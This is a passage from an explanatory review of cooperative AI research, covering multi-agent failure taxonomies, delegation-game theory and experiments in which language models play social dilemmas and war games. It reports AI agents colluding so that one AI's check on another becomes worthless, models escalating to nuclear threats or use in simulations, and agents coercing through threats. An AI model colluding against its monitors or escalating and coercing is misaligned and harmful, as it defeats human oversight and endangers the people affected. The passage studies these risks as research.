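- Adversarial optimisation: one agent exploits flaws in another's model of the world, as when a trader makes deals designed to mislead a rival's software.
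- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence, for example by posting fake reviews.
- Goal co-option: an opponent gains control of the computer on which the victim runs and changes its goal or its output.

The last three involve an attacker, and a developer could look for many such weaknesses by testing one agent against simulated opponents. Accidental steering is harder to find this way because it depends on how much all the other agents are doing.

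Manheim defined a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent harms *its own* results because of what others do. Two companies whose pricing agents successfully overcharge the public would not count, since both are doing well. Manheim also accepted the arguments of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a single dominant AI system was a more important source of existential risk. But Manheim argued that multi-agent failures deserved attention because they were already a problem and would grow as developers released more capable systems.

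### Clifton's agenda and the fear of conflict

Clifton had a different and more extreme concern, the risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, or "s-risk". The Effective Altruism Foundation first presented Clifton's agenda as its own, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent such suffering, published it in January 2020. Clifton thought conflict between powerful AI systems was among the most plausible causes. For example, an agent might threaten to cause suffering to extract concessions from someone who cares about preventing it, and then carry out the threat.

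The agenda is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton expected the losses from failed bargains to grow with the power of the parties. Machines might also be able to bind themselves to a course of action, rewrite their own programs and predict one another in ways that people cannot. These abilities could make agreements easier to keep but also make threats more believable. Clifton thought cooperation could fail among people with powerful but narrow AI tools as well as among autonomous machines.

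In a later overview of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work, Clifton lists five possible causes of conflict between intelligent agents. Four of them could lead to conflict even if each agent is aligned with its principal. Only the fifth, not wanting to reach agreement or wanting to do harm, could itself be a failure of alignment.

Researchers could still put most of their effort into single-agent alignment. A system that is indifferent to people may be more likely than one that tortures them as part of a threat, and researchers can work on the indifference directly. Clifton concedes that the case for studying conflict is clearest for people who give special weight to suffering. But a war between AI systems might also kill everyone, or waste so many resources that civilisation never recovers its prospects, and either outcome would matter on almost any moral view.

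Another response is that perhaps we should wait and concentrate on getting loyal, very capable AI assistants, since people who have them should be much better than we are at designing systems that cooperate. Clifton agrees that highly intelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, because cooperation is useful to them. But the first aligned systems will have to bargain with each other over what their successors should be like, and they could lock in bad habits as they do. Alignment may also fail before any trustworthy assistant exists, or competition may leave no time to consult one. These replies justify doing some work early, but they don't show that people can make much progress before the systems exist, which is probably the more serious doubt.

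Clifton also considers whether a unipolar world would be safer, as Bostrom's account of the singleton suggests, but leaves the question open. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are most peaceful, and one actor's attempt to become dominant could start a conflict.

### Open Problems in Cooperative AI

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" gave the field its research programme. It came out in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Dafoe worked at Oxford, and his seven co-authors worked at the AI company DeepMind. They cite ARCHES briefly and thank Critch for comments, but their own examples range from motorway driving to pandemics.

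Dafoe and colleagues say that a problem of cooperation exists when agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Cooperative AI is AI research that helps agents do so, whether they are people, machines or organisations. The field includes work on navigation apps that spread traffic across a city and on cars that negotiate a junction with each other. Researchers in many fields were already working on parts of the subject, and Dafoe and colleagues describe the new field as a bet that conversations among them would be useful. They chose the name because "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" would not convey the purpose of the research.

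They sort the abilities that agents need into four kinds.

**Understanding** is the ability to predict what others will do and why. Suppose two researchers are choosing topics. The first wants to work only on topic C and would like company. The second is happy to work on C or D, as long as they work together. If the second doesn't know the first's preference, she may choose D, and they will work apart though both would have enjoyed working on C together.

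**Communication** helps when knowing each other's preferences is not enough. In the Stag Hunt, both hunters know that the stag is better, but each needs to know that the other will hunt it too. If one says "stag", the other can believe it, because a hunter who expects a partner has no reason to go after hares. Talk works less well in Chicken. If one driver announces that he will drive straight on, the other may ignore him by pretending not to have heard.

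**Commitment** is the ability to make believable promises and threats. A prisoner in a prisoner's dilemma could solve it by binding himself to cooperate if and only if the other does. Similarly, several American states have promised to give their presidential electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise.

**Institutions** are the rules and customs that make cooperation easier, from driving on the left to a constitution. On early file-sharing networks, users sometimes refused to share with people who gave nothing back. Programmers could turn that custom into a rule by having the software slow downloads for anyone who didn't contribute.

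Greater ability does not always produce more cooperation. If two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, both defect in the tenth round because there is no later round in which the other could retaliate. Since both expect this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Players who do not reason so far ahead may cooperate for most of the game and do better.

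### How the field separates itself from alignment

Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem because the principal's wishes take priority over the agent's. Cooperative AI focuses on "horizontal" problems, which involve several principals whose wishes all count. Alignment researchers try to give an agent the right preferences, or to keep control of it if that fails. Researchers in cooperative AI mostly take preferences as given and ask how agents can do better together. Dafoe and colleagues think this difference in focus has led alignment research to neglect bargaining, trust and commitment.

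Cooperative AI and alignment overlap somewhat. An agent that bargains for someone has to know what that person wants, so both fields need ways for machines to learn human preferences. And because cooperative AI takes preferences as given, the abilities it develops would help misaligned agents work together just as they would help aligned ones. The field's success therefore depends partly on success in alignment.

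A researcher's choice of which agents' welfare to improve also matters. If two village shops stop undercutting each other, this looks like successful cooperation when the researcher considers only the shops, but their customers pay higher prices.

Dafoe and colleagues recognised this problem and devoted a chapter to the field's possible harms. People who cooperate better may use the ability against outsiders, as criminals do when they rate one another on hidden online markets. They can also use it to coerce others, because understanding people well reveals where they are vulnerable, and the ability to make binding promises also allows binding threats. Researchers can't simply remove the coercive part, because cooperation often depends on the prospect of punishment. Contracts, for example, are useful partly because courts can penalise whoever breaks them.

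They nevertheless propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability will usually do more good than harm. Cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, whereas gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both take lessons remain evenly matched. They add that larger and more inclusive groups have tended to prevail in history and biological evolution.

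The cancelling argument requires the gains to be widely shared. If one company's agents learn to make threats before anyone else's can resist them, the gains don't cancel out. Dafoe and colleagues admit that the argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth around. For destructive abilities, they rely on deterrence and cite nuclear weapons, which have not so far made the world more destructive, though that record is fairly short for a danger of this size. A more practical suggestion is to favour tools that are harder to misuse. For example, a contract that needs everyone's consent may be safer than a device that lets one agent bind itself alone.

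### The Cooperative AI Foundation

In May 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors took the argument to scientists in other fields with a comment in *Nature* that called on researchers to treat AI as deeply social. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity formed at about the same time to fund the research, has a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder. Its trustees include Dafoe, Graepel and Clifton, so the board includes both people who came to the subject through game-playing AI and people who came to it out of fear of catastrophic conflict. Clifton also works for Macroscopic Ventures.

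The foundation says it wants "differential progress", research that advances cooperation more than it advances deception or coercion. This gives it a rule for choosing grants that addresses the worry about harmful uses, but the rule may be difficult to apply because the same ability often serves both purposes. One of its grants, for 639,830 Swedish kronor, supports Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University in developing ways to measure how good AI systems are at coercion.

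The foundation made one of its earliest grants, of $500,000, for a laboratory that Vincent Conitzer set up at Carnegie Mellon University to study the foundations of cooperative AI between 2021 and 2025. It has also run summer schools and a retreat, and it funds doctoral fellowships.

### Three failures and seven risk factors

In February 2025 the foundation published the survey by Hammond and colleagues. Its 44 authors include Clifton, as well as Hughes, Leibo and Larson from the 2020 paper. The survey lists ways groups of agents can go wrong, whereas the 2020 paper listed abilities that agents need.

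"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how the agents' goals relate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate when people want cooperation and the agents have the same goals. Conflict is a failure to cooperate when people want cooperation but the agents' goals only partly overlap. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. There is no category for failed cooperation between agents with wholly opposed goals, because such agents can't both gain by cooperating.

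Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to decline as AI agents become better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want from the group.

Any of these failures can have several causes. The survey names seven risk factors, which can overlap and may not be the only ones:

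| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | Agents know different things and may hide them | A buyer's agent cannot tell whether a seller's agent is bluffing |
| **Network effects** | A small change in one agent or connection alters the whole group | A false report passes from agent to agent |
| **Selection pressures** | Training or customers' choices favour bad behaviour | Firms keep buying the agent that bargains most ruthlessly |
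| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents react to one another in a loop | Trading programs sell because other programs are selling |
| **Commitment and trust** | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they cannot withdraw | An automatic system retaliates against an attack that never happened |
| **Emergent agency** | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Termites build a mound that no single termite could |
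| **Multi-agent security** | Attackers can use, or target, many agents at once | An attacker splits a hacking job between several models |

Hammond and colleagues illustrate most of these with real events or experiments. Emergent agency is the exception. They call their discussion of it speculative and say they know of no example among advanced AI agents that poses an obvious risk.

The survey presents unwanted cooperation as something that earlier agendas had left out. This is a little unfair to Dafoe and colleagues, who had already warned in 2020 that pricing software might learn to collude. But the survey gives collusion more weight, treating it as one of the three main failures rather than a possible side effect of the field's success. Collusion also matters for single-agent alignment, because many plans for keeping a powerful AI system safe use a second system to check the first. If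 the two collude, the check is worthless, so even a developer with one principal and one product may need to know how agents cooperate.

The survey also draws more on complex systems research and computer security than the earlier agendas did. It barely covers the benefits of having many agents, a limit its authors acknowledge.

### The field in 2026

The largest sign of growth came on 11 June 2026, with the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a research funder set up by the British government. The call offered up to $1 million per project for work on the dangers of large populations of agents that belong to different owners. For comparison, the foundation's original commitment was $15 million.

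The foundation acknowledged in the announcement that most groups of agents still worked for a single principal and that systems with several principals were only beginning to appear. Much of the field is therefore preparing for a situation that was still uncommon in mid-2026.

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no security tests of the most advanced models that covered more than one system at a time. They wrote that such tests are hard because running many copies of a model is expensive and a simulated market or network may not resemble the real one closely enough. Rival developers would also have to test their agents together, which they may resist for fear of revealing commercial secrets. Hammond and colleagues suggested that government AI safety institutes could bring the developers together. Realistic test environments were among the four priorities of the 2026 funding call,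 so the funders evidently thought the existing ones were not good enough.

Nobody seems to have counted the researchers in the field, but figures from the Cooperative AI Foundation give some idea of its size. The foundation's website lists eleven staff. According to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 240 people applied for that year's doctoral fellowships, 35% more than in 2025, and 14 received one. These numbers leave out the many academics who work on multi-agent systems without using the name "cooperative AI". They suggest that the field now lacks funded places more than it lacks interested students.

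## How agents that each serve their principal can leave every principal worse off

Cooperative AI rests on the claim that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalizes this claim mathematically. Hammond also led the 2025 survey of multi-agent risks.

In a delegation game, each principal hands over all decisions to one agent, and the agents' choices together produce an outcome. The payoffs in the "agent game" are how much each agent values that outcome, and the payoffs in the "principal game" are how much each principal values it. Single-agent alignment tries to make one agent's payoffs match its principal's. If every agent's payoffs match its principal's, the two games are the same.

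### Two cars and two routes

Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway (route A) or a beachfront road (route B). Route A is worth 6 to a car and route B is worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on route A or 2 on route B. In the original example the passengers' wishes differ from their cars' objectives, and one would prefer the sea view. Suppose instead that each passenger wants exactly what the car is built to pursue:

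| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3 each | First 6, second 2 |
| **First car takes B** | First 2, second 6 | 0 each |

If the other car takes A, a car gets 3 by taking A and 2 by taking B. If the other takes B, it gets 6 by taking A and 0 by taking B. Route A is better either way, so both cars take it and the passengers get 3 each. If the cars had split up, one passenger would have gotten 6 and the other 2, for an average of 4. The welfare regret, averaged per principal, is therefore 1.

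The split would not have been a Pareto improvement, though, because the passenger on the beachfront road would have got 2 instead of 3. It would become one if the passenger on the motorway paid 2 units to the other, leaving both with 4. Two commuters who met every morning could also take turns. Without an arrangement like these, each passenger has good reason to want a car that sticks to route A.

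### A loss that both principals suffer

A prisoner's dilemma gives a cleaner case. Imagine two travel companies whose booking agents use the same reservation server. Each agent can limit its requests or flood the server with them, and the table shows how many bookings each company gets in a day:

| | Second agent limits requests | Second agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent limits requests** | 95 each | First 0, second 100 |
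| **First agent floods** | First 100, second 0 | 5 each |

Flooding the server gets an agent more bookings whatever the other agent does, so two loyal and competent agents both flood it, and each company gets 5 bookings when it could have had 95.

Sourbut and colleagues use a game of this shape for their main negative result. Put the best possible payoff at 1 and the worst at 0, and choose any small number *x*. If both agents cooperate, each principal gets 1 − *x*/2. If both defect, each gets *x*/2, and this is the only Nash equilibrium. As a share of the whole range from worst to best, the welfare regret is

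(1 − *x*/2) − *x*/2 = 1 − *x*.

In the booking example *x* is 0.1, so the companies lose 90% of the range. Making *x* smaller can bring the loss arbitrarily close to the whole range, even though both agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and always choose their best reply. Loyalty and individual competence therefore cannot guarantee the principals any fixed share of what was possible. The proof shows that such games exist, but not how often agents will meet them.

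This can happen even between agents that want almost the same thing. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower price, plus a bonus for the player who named it and minus a penalty for the other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models, uses prices from $2 to $5 with a bonus and penalty of $2. If both name $5, both get $5. But a player who expects the other to name $5 can get $6 by naming $4, a player who expects $4 can get $5 by naming $3, and the same reasoning leads both down to $2.

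If prices ran up to $1,000, the players would agree almost completely about which outcomes were good, because a $2 bonus is tiny compared with the price. They would still undercut each other down to $2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that as the number of prices grows, the agents' preferences approach perfect agreement while the welfare regret approaches the full range of possible welfare.

### Four measures and an upper limit

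Sourbut and colleagues separate four things that can go wrong, and score each from 0 to 1.

**Individual alignment** measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. The two sets of payoffs must first be put on a common scale, because a passenger who rates routes out of ten and a car that rates them out of a hundred may have the same preferences. If *d* is the distance between the rescaled payoffs, individual alignment is 1 − *d*/2, which is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposed.

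**Individual capability** is the share of the available gain that an agent gets, given what the other agents do. When the other car takes the motorway, a car that also takes it scores 1 and a car that takes the beachfront road scores 0.

**Collective alignment** compares each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about everyone's total welfare. If the outcomes are listed in the order both cars on A, only the first on A, only the second on A, and both on B, the first car's rescaled values are 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and the second car's are 0, −1/3, 1 and −1. The averages are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1. Each car's largest difference from the average is 2/3, and subtracting that from 1 gives a collective alignment of 1/3.

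**Collective capability** measures how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best possible total, by whatever means. Two cars score 0 if both end up on the motorway and 1 if they split up.

These measures appear in Theorem 1, which sets an upper limit on the principals' welfare regret:

regret ≤ *M* + *r* [(*w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*<sub>ε</sub>) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*<sub>★</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>)] + *R*

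Here *M* is the loss from agents whose preferences differ from their principals', and it is zero if individual alignment is perfect. *w*<sub>★</sub> is the highest average welfare the agents could reach, and *w*<sub>0</sub> is their average welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. *w*<sub>ε</sub> is the lowest average welfare they might settle for if they sometimes choose badly, which may be lower than *w*<sub>0</sub>. *CC* is collective capability, and *r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. *R* is a remainder that depends on how the agents weigh one principal's interests against another's.

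For the two cars, *M* and *R* are zero, *r* is 1 and neither car makes mistakes, so the limit is (1 − *CC*)(4 − 3). If the cars cannot cooperate, *CC* is 0 and the limit is 1, exactly what the passengers lost. Better single-agent alignment can reduce *M*, but not this part of the loss.

The formula is less informative about remedies. Collective capability is defined by the results that agents achieve, whether through promises, conversation or institutions. Attributing a bad result to low collective capability therefore comes close to restating the result, and although it locates the fault correctly, it doesn't show how to fix it.

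The remainder *R* matters, despite its name. Suppose the first passenger is on the way to hospital, so every outcome matters ten times as much to her. Giving her the motorway produces 60 + 2 = 62 units of welfare, while giving it to the other passenger produces 20 + 6 = 26. Individual alignment ignores how strong a preference is because it compares payoffs only after rescaling them, so two perfectly aligned and cooperative cars might count their own scores equally and have no reason to favour her. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such agents reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, but this need not be the one with the most welfare, which can only be identified by comparing the two passengers' needs.

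Sourbut and colleagues also tested their measures on randomly generated games. They set three measures to 0.9, varied the fourth and created 25 games at each step, with about ten outcomes per game. The principals' average welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents find it easy to coordinate in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, although the theoretical limits were further from the actual losses in those larger games.

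In a second experiment, they tried to infer the measures from samples of play. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. Observing agents only alone or only together reveals little about how well they would do in the other setting, which supports the complaint about developers testing their systems in isolation. However, random payoffs are a poor imitation of a market or a road, so the effect sizes don't carry over.

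### Language models that share a lake

These results concern ideal agents. To test whether actual AI systems fail in the same ways, researchers mostly have language models play games.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built an early and influential simulation called GovSim, described in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a model play villagers who fish in one lake, which holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then learn what the others took and discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. The villagers can therefore take a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

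Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent stories about grazing sheep and polluting a river. With most models, the resource never survived the full 12 months. With GPT-4o, the best model, it survived in 53.3% of runs. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four established villagers, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%.

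GovSim is only partial evidence that loyal agents can leave every principal worse off. Even a completely selfish villager has reason to want fish next month, and Piatti and colleagues trace many collapses to models that failed to work out the long-term effects of a large catch. That is a limit of the individual models, which developers could expect to fix by building more capable ones.

Later results in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) are much better, but the rules reward restraint more. Four agents shared a pool of $120 that also doubled each round, but here money left in the pool paid every agent a share in each round. Five of the six models in the main results preserved the pool in every run. GPT-4o was one of the five, so the improvement can't all come from newer models.

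Borah then gave one agent, the "king", the right to move last and take as much as it liked. GPT-5, which had preserved the pool in every run, now never did. Of the six models, only GPT-4o still preserved it every time. Borah ran each version only five times, but the change was large. In most games of this kind the agents are equals, but agents working for a multinational and for a corner shop would not be.

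### Stronger reasoning and cooperation

If models failed to cooperate only because they reasoned badly, better reasoning should help. The first experiments on this found the opposite. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma 100 times:

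| Developer | Ordinary model | Cooperated | Reasoning model | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| **Google** | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| **DeepSeek** | V3 | 3 | R1 | 0 |
| **Anthropic** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | the same, with extended thinking | 96 |

Differences in training might explain some of these gaps, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within one model. They used a public goods game, in which four players can each keep their money or put it into a pot that the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Each pound contributed returns only 50p to the contributor, but everyone does better if everyone contributes than if no one does. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time after 15 steps of reasoning.

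Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while those made up entirely of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points while taking a share of the pot. A company that compared the two agents in a mixed group would probably buy o1, even though groups with more copies of o1 earned less.

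Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where agents could punish one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each to contribute or keep. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. But one reasoning model, o3-mini, increased its contributions from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as the experimenters raised its reasoning effort. Its earnings still fell, to less than the agents would have had if none had contributed. The likely cause is punishment, which took one token from the punisher and three from the victim.

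By 2026, reasoning ability no longer separated cooperative models from uncooperative ones. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People average about 37% in single-round games. Which company developed a model predicted its behaviour better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

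The models also differed in how they treated the last of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated fairly often until the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Gemini's pattern fits an agent that cooperates to earn future rewards. Affonso could not rule out that Claude had simply failed to reason that no later round could reward its cooperation.

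Tewolde and colleagues found far less variety. They told each model to maximise its own score in social dilemmas played only once. All the recent models defected nearly every time, including two that answered without extended reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. A model told to maximise its own score is following its instructions when it defects in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Affonso's games usually had several rounds, so cooperating could raise a model's own score, and the two sets of results are compatible.

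Agents can fail to cooperate because they fear that others won't. Developers trained the model Avalon-M1 on rewards for a group as a whole. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the smaller version's contributions in a public goods game rose early in training, then collapsed and only partly recovered. In the Stag Hunt, it chose the stag less and less often. Its explanations had also grown longer by then, and they mentioned the safety of a guaranteed payoff more often, but self-interest no more often than before. In Clifton's terms, this looks like fear rather than greed, and it suggests that even an agent trained for the common good may not trust others to cooperate.

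Stronger reasoning therefore makes models better at noticing when defection would benefit them, but it doesn't generally make them uncooperative. Whether they then defect depends on their training, their instructions and whether the other side can respond.

### Arrangements that make cooperation pay

If the last of these is what matters most, changing the rules should change the behaviour even of selfish agents. Tewolde and colleagues tried four arrangements that game theorists have long known can make cooperation an equilibrium. They ran six models against one another in four social dilemmas, scoring universal defection as 0% and universal cooperation as 100%:

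| Arrangement | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | The agents play once | 7% |
| **Reputation** | Each round brings a new partner, whose past choices are visible | 32% |
| **Repetition** | The same agents meet again and can retaliate | 59% |
| **Mediation** | Agents may let a neutral program choose for them, on terms known in advance | 70% |
| **Contracts** | Agents may agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% |

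The models usually explained their cooperation as the best way to serve their own interests. All four arrangements can in principle support full cooperation, so their scores differ because of how well the models used them. The score for reputation fell from 32% to 23% when agents could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.

In a delegation game, these arrangements raise collective capability. The contract generalizes the payment between the two passengers, and it works without changing what either agent wants. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four arrangements. For example, an agent that expects everyone else to reject the contract gains nothing by signing it.

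The arrangements also change which agents survive competition. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever model earns most. The score rose to nearly 100% with repetition, mediation or contracts, but fell from 7% to 2% without any arrangement, as the few cooperative agents died out.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of selection on a larger scale in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models to write strategies for an assistant, favouring either the group or the individual user, and then to turn those strategies into code. In a simulated population of 512 users, users copied the choice of model and attitude from others who were earning more. The agents were anonymous and could not talk to each other.

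Willis and colleagues scored welfare from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. When agents met in groups of four, the population settled at 65% in a public goods game, 57% in a game about preventing a disaster and 91% in a game about a shared resource. In groups of 64, the figures were 4%, 23% and 15%, and most users had chosen selfish assistants. Small groups did better, probably because some happened to consist entirely of cooperators, which is rare in a group of 64, and these cooperators earned enough for others to copy them.

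In this simulation, a user who switches to a selfish assistant gets what they asked for and usually earns more as a result, but the harm comes from many users switching.

### War games

War is an extreme case of a loss that both sides could have avoided. Several researchers have put language models in command of simulated countries, including Rivera and colleagues, who ran a war game among invented nations in 2024. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models in that game escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

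Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, repeated the exercise with newer models and a more detailed game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do, from surrender to a full nuclear attack. No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

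Payne's game may exaggerate the danger of governments' systems behaving like this. Every match produced a winner, so the models may have treated the crisis as a contest in which backing down meant losing. The results also depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 lost every match without a deadline and won 75% of those with one.

Jensen and colleagues instead asked eight models to advise one country at a time in 76 crises that specialists had written. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and most of these were threats. The study is weaker evidence about what happens when agents interact, because no opponent was choosing at the same time.

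### What toy games show about deployed systems

There is good reason to distrust all these experiments. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, changing only the order of the possible answers. All five answers were the same on just 43% of the questions about escalation. If a model's advice on nuclear war depends that much on chance, its choice in a single prisoner's dilemma may not reflect any stable disposition.

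Models' dispositions also change between versions. Payne describes a 2025 tournament, run with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which Google's Gemini was ruthless and OpenAI's models were too cooperative. In Affonso's figures for newer models, cooperation rises for Google's models and falls almost to zero for some of OpenAI's. A company that chose its agent based on the first result could have got the opposite of what it wanted.

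Most of these experiments also have no principal. The villagers in GovSim fish for themselves, and o1 keeps its own points. An agent with a client might be failing in its duty if it gave money away to strangers. If GPT-4o had been playing for a principal, that principal could have complained that it earned less than o1 in the same group. It would therefore be a mistake to infer misalignment from low cooperation rates, or to infer from high ones that loyal agents no longer leave their principals worse off.

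Real agents also seldom meet anonymously and only once. Businesses have courts, reputations and returning customers, and Tewolde and colleagues' own results suggest that these help a great deal. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) also reports more encouraging results for repeated play. Against 240 well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, language models tended to be nice and generous, while still retaliating when provoked.

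These objections weaken some findings more than others. A figure such as 53.3% survival or 16% cooperation is a poor forecast of anything outside the game that produced it. Comparisons in which the experimenters changed only one thing are more reliable. Adding reasoning steps to GPT-4o, letting agents sign contracts and enlarging a group from 4 to 64 all had large effects, mostly in the direction game theory predicts. Willis and colleagues rightly offer their own simulation as an indication of risks, not a forecast.

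Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues cite AI companies' automated programs for collecting training data, which competed to download material from small code-hosting websites and knocked some of the sites offline with heavy traffic. This could happen without any company wanting it, as long as each wanted the data promptly and had a program that fetched it, much like the two booking agents.

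A defender of single-agent alignment can accept all this and argue that society needs good institutions for AI agents, as it does for people, while alignment research continues as before without trying to give all agents one shared goal. On this view, loyal and intelligent agents should want contracts, since the models that signed them in Tewolde and colleagues' tests did so for selfish reasons. This is a fair division of labour, but it means that aligning each agent separately is not enough, because a contract needs at least two parties and someone to enforce it. Private information and threats can also prevent agents from agreeing on terms, and some of those affected may have no contract at all, as was the case for the operators of the code-hosting sites that programs overloaded.

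## Miscoordination, cascades and shared flaws

In the dilemmas described so far, at least one agent can gain by letting the others down. Groups of agents can also fail when none of them would gain from this. Two people who meet in a corridor can block each other by repeatedly stepping to the same side, even though both want to get past.

Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination rather than conflict, because the agents have the same goal. A developer can give two AI agents exactly the same goal, which human teammates rarely have, since each may want to score the winning point. This may well happen when one principal splits a job among several agents, either because parts of it have to happen in different places at once or so that other agents can carry on if one breaks down. Agents with different principals can also come close to having the same goal. Two self-driving cars on a narrow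 road may have different owners, but a crash would harm each owner far more than risky overtaking could benefit them.

### Two cars and an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A third model described pictures of road scenes to both, and each decided what to do. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Copies without this training failed in only 2 of 40, presumably because they had the same default behavior.

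The experiment is small, and its designers built the clash into it. A carmaker would also be unlikely to sell a car in Dallas with settings meant for Delhi. But the experiment shows that training can make each agent better suited to its own surroundings while making the pair work less well together.

This is much like the chauffeur who had only driven on the left. A developer could test its model alone to find out which way it pulls over, but neither model is faulty in the setting it was built for, so the developer has no reason to check without knowing what the other model will do.

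### Why practising with oneself is no protection

Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works well for constant-sum games such as chess, but in a cooperative game the copies may settle on a code that nobody else knows.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with a simple game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. The pair wins 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a lamp for free, or spend 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game and take a point or less.

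Copies that practise together can learn that "on" means cat, or that "on" means dog, and score 10 every time. With a stranger, suppose *p* is the probability that both use the same code. Signalling is then worth

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10,

while removing the wall is always worth 10 − 5 = 5. Signalling is the better choice only if *p* is above three quarters. If neither code is more obvious than the other, *p* is one half and signalling is worth nothing on average.

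The same thing happens in more complicated games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gives results for Overcooked V2, a game in which two players cook together. Across six kitchens, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged between 145 and 195 points with their own copies. With partners that the same developer had trained in the same way from a different random starting point, they averaged between −81 and 40.

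Researchers working on "zero-shot coordination" try to train agents that can work with unfamiliar partners at the first meeting. One method, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of a game to discourage arbitrary choices. If training randomly swaps the meanings of "on" and "off" for one player, signalling with the lamp scores nothing on average, so removing the wall becomes the better strategy. But the designer has to know which features of the game are interchangeable. Another method, off-belief learning, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as though they came from a fixed, known strategy. This prevents the agents from developing private codes, but it takes a lot of computation. Developers can also train an agent with a varied population of partners, though it is hard to know whether those partners resemble the strangers the agent will meet.

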